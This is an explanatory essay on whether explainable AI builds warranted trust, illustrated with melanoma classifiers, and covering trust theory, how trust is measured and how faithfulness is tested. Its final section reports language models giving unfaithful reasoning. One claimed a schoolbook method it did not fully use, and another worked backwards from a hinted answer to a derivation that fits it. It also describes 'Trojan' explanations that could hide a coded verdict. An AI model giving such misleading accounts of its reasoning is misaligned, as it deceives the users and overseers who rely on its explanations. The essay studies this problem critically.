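# Trust in Explainable AI: Confidence in a System and the Accuracy of Its Explanations

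## What explainable AI is and why it is expected to build trust

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of giving people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Early AI programs mostly worked by logical inference and could list the steps that led to a conclusion. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, trace the newer need for explanation to the success of machine learning, whose best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Researchers call such a system a black box. Much of the interest in explaining these systems comes from the hope that people who know why a system gave an answer will be more willing to depend on it.

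Suppose a program labels a dermatologist's photograph of a dark mole as melanoma, the cancer responsible for most skin cancer deaths. If the doctor had thought the mole harmless, the label alone doesn't show whether the doctor or the program missed something. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also explains its diagnoses. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with features from a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and a network learned to detect each feature. The system checks a new image for each feature and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It shows the doctor the diagnosis, the names of the features and outlines on the image where it found them.

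### The kinds of explanation

Other systems would explain the same label differently. In skin-cancer work, they usually mark parts of the picture. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found image-based explanations in 17 of the 26 papers they reviewed. These explanations are often heatmaps, with warm colours over the regions that contributed most to the output.

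*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known way to find those regions. To explain the melanoma label, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the probability of melanoma that the classifier assigns to each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and displays the patches with the largest weights. In symbols, the explanation is the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the classifier, π measures closeness to the original image, *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near that image, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The explanation therefore describes how the classifier behaves on images close to this one, and a different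 mole may need a different explanation.

A highlighted patch shows the doctor where the classifier was sensitive but not what it responded to there. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious structure inside the highlighted area will naturally assume that the system used it, but the area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a certified network for which surgical skin markings raised the melanoma scores and lowered specificity, the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

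To explain a result by similar examples, the program retrieves earlier images that its network treats as close to the new one, so the doctor can compare the mole with several confirmed melanomas. Some models also classify by comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes one that relies on prototypes, which are stored typical parts of lesions. Users can refine these prototypes so that the model ignores anything outside the lesion. The doctor still has to guess which features made the network treat two images as similar.

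A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the output. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) contrast highlighting parts of an image with modifying the image so that the classifier would have made a different prediction. For the mole, the modified image might be nearly identical, but with paler, more even pigment and the label "benign". DeGrave and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers by generating versions of each lesion that the classifier rated as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then judged which features had changed, as HealthITAnalytics reported. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the classifiers used pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

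Counterfactual images have their own weakness because another AI model usually has to generate them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a changed image may reflect the image generator's tendencies instead of the classifier's decision boundary. Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem in their own generator. When they increased pigmentation, a separately trained evaluator measured a change of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation and 7.2 in a different feature, a blue-whitish veil. If the melanoma score then rises, it's hard to tell which change caused it.

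Other explanations use words. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary or professional language. For one melanoma, the system in *VL-MedGuide* (2025) wrote that the lesion showed "marked asymmetry, irregular borders, and multiple colors", and it named the standard checklist those signs belong to. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, so the doctor reads what look like the steps toward the diagnosis.

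*DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe a lesion, reason about it and only then diagnose. The example rationales came from another language model, which was given the confirmed diagnosis and asked to explain how the image led there. The examples therefore read like investigations, even though the diagnosis was known from the start. A later training stage rewarded the new model for naming features that matched a reference list for the image. This should make its statements about the lesion more accurate, but the reward did not measure whether the diagnosis depended on them.

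Heatmaps, LIME and most counterfactual images are post hoc explanations, produced after the output by a separate procedure or a second request to the model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose computation passes through steps that a person can follow. Chanda and colleagues' system combines both approaches. Doctors can inspect its two-feature rule, and a doctor who rejects one of exactly two listed features knows that the rule no longer supports the diagnosis. How the network recognises a "grey pattern" remains obscure, and the outlines come from a post hoc heatmap method called Grad-CAM. Reasoning traces do not fit neatly into either category. They come before the answer, so they look like part of the computation, but a model can write steps that have little influence on its conclusion.

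Post hoc methods dominate in this area. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI for magnified skin images used them. They are popular in large part because they come ready-made in software libraries and need no expert annotations. They also work on existing models, and Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a tool that could explain any classifier, including future ones. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they settled for faithfulness near the case at hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is not enough for high-stakes decisions and objects to using post hoc explanations for them at all.

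### Where the expectation of trust came from

Ribeiro and colleagues began by observing that people will not use a model they do not trust. In their opening example, a program predicts that a patient has flu. Their method, LIME, lists the patient's sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and a doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge of flu. They argued that explanations are important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

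Their best-remembered experiment tested instead whether explanations would reduce trust in a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students with training in machine learning ten of its predictions, eight of which were right. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world before seeing explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, which suggests that the students had found the fault and had not merely become more suspicious. The experiment did not include a good classifier, so it could not show whether explanations would also lead students to distrust one by mistake.

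In another of their experiments, one option was better than the other. Workers from an online job market, none of them experts in machine learning, compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. On held-out posts from the original newsgroups, the worse classifier scored 94.0% and the better one 88.6%, because the worse one exploited accidental patterns in that data, such as words in the message headers. On new web pages, the worse one scored 57.3% and the better one 69.0%, so anyone relying on the newsgroup scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. Workers who saw which words each classifier relied on were good at choosing the right one.

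The LIME paper has two aims, to win trust and to show when to withhold it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that the paper's general statements lean towards winning trust, and they see the same emphasis in much of the work on explainable AI.

The other main origin is a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a program that often raises false alarms, and who must decide which to pass on. The analyst wants to know why the program flagged an item, when it fails and when to trust it. Eleven teams built systems using three strategies: neural networks modified to learn explainable features,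 models with an interpretable structure, and methods like LIME that treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

The word "appropriately" is important in that aim, and the programme planned its evaluations accordingly. Gunning and Aha held that no automatic score could determine whether an explanation was effective. The teams were to run experiments in which people did a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and to measure participants' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance and trust. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with making post hoc methods mainstream. They name the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation as a second influence, because the regulation made explanation a matter of legal compliance. By 2021,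 explainability seemed to be the most common concept in AI guidelines around the world, according to *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021).

### The explainability-trust hypothesis

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the common expectation that "explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder" the explainability-trust hypothesis. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system. They quote a dozen publications that endorse the hypothesis more or less outright, and five more cautious ones, most of which speak of "appropriate" trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) also finds that the literature assumes explanation comes first and trust follows. It raises another possibility, that people may need trust because explanation is difficult.

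The hypothesis literally claims only that explanations raise trust. To justify building explainable systems, it must also claim that this trust is deserved. A manufacturer who only wants customers might be content with the first claim, but nobody else should be. Cautious authors try to include the second by specifying "appropriate" trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022) include both claims in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, where an explanation fosters trust when it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and also leads the person to rely on the system without monitoring it.

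People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Kästner and colleagues give the examples of a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system that works perfectly well. They add that an explanation may lower trust by revealing a defect. This happened in the wolf and husky experiment, which counts against the claim that explanations increase trust, even though the explanation worked as intended.

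Chanda and colleagues' study of the skin-lesion system found stronger evidence that explanations increase trust than that they improve accuracy. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first with the system's labels alone and then with labels and explanations. Explanations raised the clinicians' trust ratings by about 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians also trusted the system about as much on images where it reported low certainty (an average rating of 6.96) as on the rest (6.95). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without them. The extra trust may therefore have been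 partly justified, but the trust ratings alone could not show this.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have changed the setting by producing fluent explanations by default, with no guarantee that the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation correctly reports how the model reached its output. A doctor who asks a language model about a mole gets reasons in professional vocabulary whether or not anyone designed an explanation method.

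Even the statements about the lesion can be unreliable. *Skin-R1* (2025), which presents another model that reasons before it diagnoses, reports that the model sometimes adds speculative assumptions beyond what the image shows. Yet such text can increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who saw a visual explanation with a language model's commentary felt that they understood the system better, and reported more trust in it, than people who saw only the visual explanation. The feeling of understanding helped explain the added trust, but it does not show that people understood the system correctly. The same doubt applies to a dermatologist who reads a persuasive paragraph about a mole and concludes that the program is competent. Are the explanations that raise people's confidence in a system's competence the accurate ones?

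## Trust, confidence and reliance

A dermatologist who reads a persuasive paragraph and concludes that a program is competent has become more confident that the program is right. Trust involves more than confidence, since the same doctor may think the program is 90% accurate and still refuse to skip a biopsy based on its output, or may suspect that its makers care more about sales than about patients. People also act on the outputs of systems they do not trust at all. Researchers identified most of these differences first for trust between people, then for trust in autopilots and factory controls, well before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

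### What trust rests on

Research on trust in AI usually takes its definition from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important and accepts the risk of loss, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This willingness is distinct from actually taking the risk, since an employee may be willing to confide in a manager but never have a reason to.

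Mayer and colleagues found three grounds for this willingness in earlier work. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. In their example, a well-meaning mentor who doesn't know the company can damage an employee's career, while an able and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use the employee's confession of mistakes to help the company. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, and this propensity matters most before they know much about the other party.

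Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines to explain why people sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in control for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They also matched each ground of trust in people to a kind of information about automation.

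| Trust in people (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) | A doctor's question about a melanoma program |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often does it classify moles correctly? |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it respond to the mole or to the ruler beside it? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did they build it to diagnose patients like this one? |

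Confidence in a system's competence belongs only to the first row, performance, while explanations mostly supply information for the second, process. Explanations can still raise confidence because people use what they know about one row to judge another. Lee and See describe how a person who understands the process can estimate the performance. The doctor reads how the program arrived at "melanoma", finds the method sensible and infers that the program is usually right. This inference is justified only if the explanation describes the process the program actually used.

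The parallel between trust in people and trust in machines is inexact in places, especially for benevolence. Lee and See count purpose as satisfied to the degree that people use a system as its designers intended. Gamblers use slot machines as intended, but that doesn't mean the designers had the gamblers' interests at heart. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, noticed the same problem in a questionnaire that follows Lee and See's scheme. Its items on purpose concern whether the system is built for the task, but a system can be built for a task with bad intentions.

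Lee and See also separated trust from reliance, which is acting on a system's output. In their account, trust is an attitude formed from beliefs about the system. It shapes the intention to rely on the system, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort seems to outweigh the benefit.

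### Where confidence ends and trust begins

Scholars who distinguish confidence from trust draw the line in different places. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) bases the distinction on whether a person sees a choice. People who leave home without a weapon, or walk beside traffic without expecting a car to swerve into them, have confidence because they do not consider any alternative. Someone who buys a used car or leaves a child with a babysitter is trusting, because they could have declined. People blame the world when confidence fails, but when trust fails they also regret their own decision. Luhmann says explicitly that the distinction does not depend on probability.

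On this view, a patient whose hospital runs every photograph through a melanoma program without telling them has at most confidence in the program, while a patient who chooses a phone app over an appointment trusts the app. One attitude can turn into the other, as when elections give people a say over politicians they previously had to put up with.

*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) describes a model by Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle, who study how people respond to information about risk. In this model, people base confidence on an adviser's past performance and trust on the belief that the adviser shares their values. Both make people more willing to cooperate.

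Twyman and colleagues tested the model on 152 students, who estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as fishing, mining and taking heroin. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's estimates typically differed from the true figure by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. After 16 rounds with feedback, the students made 16 more estimates without it. The experimenters also showed a photograph of each adviser, with answers to five statements such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser had answered exactly as the student had, and the other had given opposite answers.

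To see how far students leaned towards the better adviser, the experimenters computed

|*J* − *W*| / (|*J* − *W*| + |*J* − *B*|),

where *J* is the student's estimate, *B* the better adviser's and *W* the worse one's. If *B* is 10 deaths per million, *W* is 14 and the student says 11, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means equal weight. The averages were 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Shared values raised the weight that students gave to an adviser, by an amount that did not detectably depend on the adviser's accuracy. So did being of the same sex and age group. Neither kind of similarity had any bearing on who was right about fishing. Competence and shared values therefore seem to be separate routes to influence, and people can travel the second one on very thin evidence.

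A third distinction concerns scope. Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, treats confidence as a judgement of how probable a specific event is, as when a laboratory participant is 80% sure that two lines are parallel. Trust covers a whole pattern of behaviour and the reasons behind it, and arises only when something is at stake.

These distinctions differ from one another, which explains some of the confusion in the literature. Siegrist later wrote a short article, *Trust and Confidence* (2010), on how hard it is to tell the two apart in research. For explanations, the useful notion of confidence is a person's belief about how likely an agent is to be right or to perform well, which is close to Adams's notion and to Siegrist and Earle's. Luhmann's point about choice still matters, but it is more about the situation than the belief. A person's confidence in an agent is also different from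 the certainty the agent expresses through its tone or the percentages it gives.

A person's confidence in their own skill also affects reliance. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. According to Visser and colleagues, operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two doctors with the same opinion of a melanoma program may therefore rely on it differently if one is more confident in their own judgement after thirty years of diagnosing moles.

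In Chanda and colleagues' study of the skin-lesion system, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system and also their confidence in their own diagnoses. If reliance depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence, the first effect would increase reliance and the second would reduce it. The two may not cancel out, since the diagnoses already took the system's advice into account, but a rise in trust ratings would be a poor guide to how much more the clinicians relied on the system.

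### Three hard cases

A nurse at a remote clinic might have seen a melanoma program miss cancers but still use it because no dermatologist is within reach. Mayer and colleagues note that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative or when some outside control protects them. The nurse relies on the program every day and is unwillingly exposed to its mistakes. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often the nurse followed the program would record high trust. Luhmann's terms "trust" and "confidence" don't fit the nurse, who neither chose the risk freely nor expects things to go well. Luhmann calls people who must take part in a system without confidence in it "alienated".

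Suppose a company that sells mole removals offers a free app for checking moles. A user may believe that the app recognises melanoma as well as any doctor, but also suspect that the company set a low threshold for flagging moles to bring in customers. The user is then confident in the app's ability but not in the company's benevolence, which Everett and colleagues describe as performance trust without moral trust. Their clearest example is a weapon that selects its own targets. People can accept that such weapons might be more efficient than soldiers and still strongly distrust them. Everett and colleagues also cite a preprint on 20 AI systems, in which perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as killer drones.

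Researchers have not settled whether great skill can make up for doubtful motives. Mayer and colleagues thought that a lack of any one ground for trust could undermine it, but they left open how low each could go. In Twyman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and shared values had separate effects, so a good record still counted in favour of an adviser whose values participants did not share. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter*, treat character as changing how much competence counts, and suggest that assurance from the situation may substitute for good character. A regulator who audits the app's threshold could provide such assurance, but a heatmap could not, however well it showed that the app was responding to the mole.

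Trust can also be limited to one task. A doctor may depend on a program to sort photographs of moles on adults' backs but ignore it for children or for marks under a fingernail. Mayer and colleagues include this in their account of ability, where a firm may trust an engineer to do analysis but not to deal with a customer. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it reflects what each part or mode of a system can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts two-place trust, where one party simply trusts another, with three-place trust, where one party trusts another to do a particular thing. "Do you trust AI?" is a two-place question because it doesn't specify a task. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff, so their answers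 depended a good deal on what the AI was for.

### Contracts and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in relation to a contract, which is anything a user expects a system to uphold. A contract might be a level of accuracy on a certain kind of image, equal treatment of patients with different skin tones, or a promise to keep photographs private. A person trusts the system with respect to a contract if they believe the system will uphold it and accept being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore requires a perceived risk. The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold that contract, so the same program can be trustworthy for accuracy but not for privacy.

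In their account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they ask whether the person's trust would change if someone changed the system's ability to keep the contract. If an engineer secretly damaged a melanoma program until its diagnoses were little better than guesses, a doctor whose trust came from checking its results against biopsies would trust it less. A doctor who trusted the program because of its attractive interface would trust it as much as before. That doctor's trust was unwarranted even before the damage, when the program deserved it.

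Warranted trust, which responds to a system's actual quality, differs from calibrated trust, which Lee and See define as a match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. A doctor who trusts every program moderately will be well calibrated, by luck, when using a moderately good one. Trust can also respond to a system's actual quality and still be somewhat too high.

Jacovi and colleagues then distinguish two ways trust can become warranted. Trust is intrinsic when the user can see how the system reaches its outputs and finds that this agrees with their own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from outside evidence about behaviour, such as test results, a record in use, or the approval of an expert who has examined the system. A patient can trust a doctor in either way, by following the doctor's argument or by knowing that the doctor's previous patients got better.

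Each source of trust can mislead. Extrinsic trust is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup experiment, the classifier with the higher test score did worse on new web pages. Intrinsic trust is reliable only if the user sees the real process and has sound ideas about what a good process looks like. A dermatologist who sees a program respond to an irregular border will approve, because dermatologists use that sign too. If the program has found a valid sign that no dermatologist knows, the same doctor may wrongly trust it less.

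Most explanation methods aim at intrinsic trust, where the requirement that a system's trustworthiness cause the trust is hard to meet. If an explanation would have looked just as sensible for a damaged program, the trust it produces is unwarranted, even if that trust seemed reasonable to the doctor who read the explanation.

### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think that talk of trust in AI is confused. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls it "conceptual nonsense" and others who hold that "people trust people, not technology". They argue that we rely on chairs and computers, and are annoyed when they fail, but that trust involves expecting the other party to be moved by goodwill towards us or to answer to a commitment. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* shaped the modern debate, held that people can betray our trust,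 whereas things on which we merely rely can only disappoint us. On this view, what people call trust in AI is just reliance, because an AI system has neither goodwill nor commitments.

Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers say about the concept. In a preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not to say the same of the moon or the number five. This is good evidence about psychology, but it does little to refute the philosophical claim, because people may be making the mistake that the critics describe. Everett and colleagues concede that trust in AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but they keep the term because researchers need it to describe behaviour.

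Another reply is that the goodwill belongs to the people responsible for the machine. Someone who installs the mole-checking app can trust the company to have set its threshold honestly, and can feel betrayed if it did not. This explains Lee and See's category of purpose, which was already about designers. On this view the critics are mostly right, since the trust is in people rather than in the machine.

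Another reply is to use a less demanding definition of trust, one that does not require goodwill. Lee and See define trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help, and Jacovi and colleagues define it as an expectation about a contract. Both differ from what Mayer and colleagues defined, which is trust in a party that the truster perceives as acting "with volition". A user who believes that a chatbot has a will of its own meets that condition even if the chatbot has none.

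The critics seem right that the richer kind of trust would be misplaced in today's systems, but the point has limited consequences for explanations. People can still judge a machine's competence, correctly or not, and act on that judgment when the stakes are high. The objection has more force for benevolence, because if a language model cannot care about a patient, a warm and considerate explanation is no evidence that it does.

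### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire, which tends to blur these distinctions. The twelve-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is still among the most popular. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about competence, or something close to it, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system", and with statements about morality, such as "The system has integrity" and "The system is deceptive". Researchers often average all twelve ratings into one score.

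Other questionnaires focus more on confidence. In a study of drivers' trust in cruise control, Béatrice Cahour and Jean-François Forzy combined confidence in the system and a feeling of trust in it in one question. Robert Hoffman and colleagues drew on earlier scales to write one for explainable AI, which opens with "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well." A recent three-item scale listed by Everett and colleagues includes "I am confident in the AI assistant".

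A reported link between confidence and trust can therefore be partly an artefact of the wording. Suppose a researcher measures confidence with a single question and trust with a questionnaire of *k* items, one of which repeats that question. If all the items vary equally and the other answers have nothing to do with confidence, the two scores will still correlate at 1/√*k*, which is 0.29 for twelve items and 0.58 for three. In practice the other items are also related to confidence, so the correlation will be higher, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the repeated question. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate trust from expectations about a system's abilities, or should want to. That may be fair for a general measure of attitudes, but a study of whether confidence leads to trust needs to measure the two separately.

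Averaging also assumes that distrust is the absence of trust, so that agreeing with "deceptive" cancels agreeing with "reliable". Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, though they admit that this view has had little empirical testing. On this view, a doctor can have high trust and high distrust at once, using a program's advice while watching closely for its mistakes. A single averaged score would make this doctor look like one with no strong opinion.

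Researchers can instead measure trust by what people do, counting how often they agree with a system's advice (the agreement rate) or how often people who first disagreed change their answer (the switch rate). Some have adapted an economics game so that a player sends money to an AI partner and hopes to get some back. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

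In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants looked at the grades, family background and finances of 15 real but anonymous students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They were also shown predictions from a supposed AI system, which were prepared in advance and wrong in four of the 15 cases. About half the participants had to make an initial prediction before seeing the system's, and about half saw an explanation that highlighted the three most relevant facts. Participants weren't told the correct answers during the task. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

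Reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in each. People who felt they knew the subject reported more trust than others but did not rely on the system more. The explanations had no clear effect on reliance, and their effect on reported trust depended on the procedure. Among people who answered before seeing the prediction, those shown explanations reported more trust than those who were not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw the prediction straight away, those shown explanations reported less trust (3.09 against 3.25).

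Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct. They also point out that agreement can be a misleading measure of reliance, because a participant whose own guesses usually match the system's will agree with it most of the time without deferring to it. The switch rate avoids that problem because it counts only cases where the participant and the system disagreed at first.

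However, the weak correlation is limited evidence of a weak link between trust and reliance, because 15 yes-or-no decisions measure each person's reliance only coarsely. On average, participants agreed with the system 73.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points between people. If every participant had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing on each case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.4 points. Much of the variation in agreement may therefore be noise, which no questionnaire could predict, and the true link between trust and reliance could be a good deal stronger than 0.25.

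The participants also had nothing at stake, since they received a fixed £3 and their answers did not affect the students whose futures they were judging. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, trust requires having something at stake, so the questionnaire probably measured something closer to confidence in the system's competence.

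## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

A doctor who trusts a program that diagnoses melanoma because of its explanations needs those explanations to be accurate. An explanation can be accurate about the program without being accurate about the mole, and vice versa. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output, and sound if its statements about the subject matter are true and support the answer. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or sound. It is informative if it helps people tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, which is what a doctor deciding whether to follow the program most needs.

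Authors define an accurate explanation in different ways. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) treat faithfulness and plausibility as independent, and consider plausibility important but dispensable. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard for the reasoning traces of language models. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the trace must disclose every critical cause. They add soundness as a fourth condition but concede that it isn't strictly required, because a model can report bad reasoning correctly.

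### How the properties come apart

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it had also used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Barez and colleagues cite this as a case where the stated reasoning leaves out part of the actual process. The explanation was sound but unfaithful. The school method does give 95, so the omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sum. Barez and colleagues also describe a medical example, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge.

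An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays has learned to predict pneumonia from a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner, because that hospital treats many pneumonia patients. An explanation that attributes the prediction to the label would be faithful, but few doctors would find it convincing, since the label is no medical reason to diagnose pneumonia. It would still be very useful to them, because they would know to ignore the prediction. The highlighted snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment was useful to the students in the same way.

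Some explanations look careful but are neither faithful nor sound. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended at 4, but its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

A faithful explanation can also mislead people who misunderstand what it means. Some text classifiers have two parts, one that selects words and another that gives a verdict. Because the second part sees only the selected words, researchers usually accept those words as a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first part could make the decision itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near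 the beginning of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". A user would assume that the meaning of the words had mattered. They call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained another network to predict the verdicts of such classifiers from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it correctly predicted 69% of one classifier's verdicts and 54% of another's. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifiers used such a code, only that they could have.

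An explanation is informative if it differs between right and wrong answers. If a melanoma program truthfully reports for every mole that it examined the border and the colours, its explanation is faithful but useless for spotting mistakes. When an assistant misreads a contract and quotes an irrelevant clause as support, a reader can detect the mistake from the quotation, even if the quotation played no part in producing the answer.

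### Testing highlighted features

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a neural network's output and compare them with an explanation, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. For highlighted features, the usual test is to remove them and see how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores of this kind for text classifiers. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

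comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

An accurate explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words a classifier relied on should lower the probability it assigns to its prediction. It should have low sufficiency, despite the name, because sufficiency measures how much that probability falls when the classifier receives only the highlighted words.

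Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me" is positive, and an explanation highlights "superb" and "moved". Without those words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only those words it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. The highlights do well on both measures. Now suppose the explanation highlights only "superb". If the probability stays at 0.80 without that word because "moved" is still there, comprehensiveness drops to 0.10, even though "superb" did contribute. A low comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the highlights are wrong, or that the text contained several good reasons and the explanation gave only one.

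These scores can separate faithful highlights from plausible ones. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words by importance in the same film-review classifier, averaging the scores over removals of between 1% and 50% of the words. Ranking by attention, the weights a network gives to words as it processes a text, agreed best with the passages people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random, so the words that best matched people's choices were not the ones the classifier depended on most.

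The main objection is that removal creates unnatural inputs. "The plot drags, but the acting is and the ending me" isn't English, and the classifier's confidence may drop because such text was rare in its training data, regardless of how much the missing words contributed to the original prediction. LIME's photographs with greyed-out patches have the same problem.

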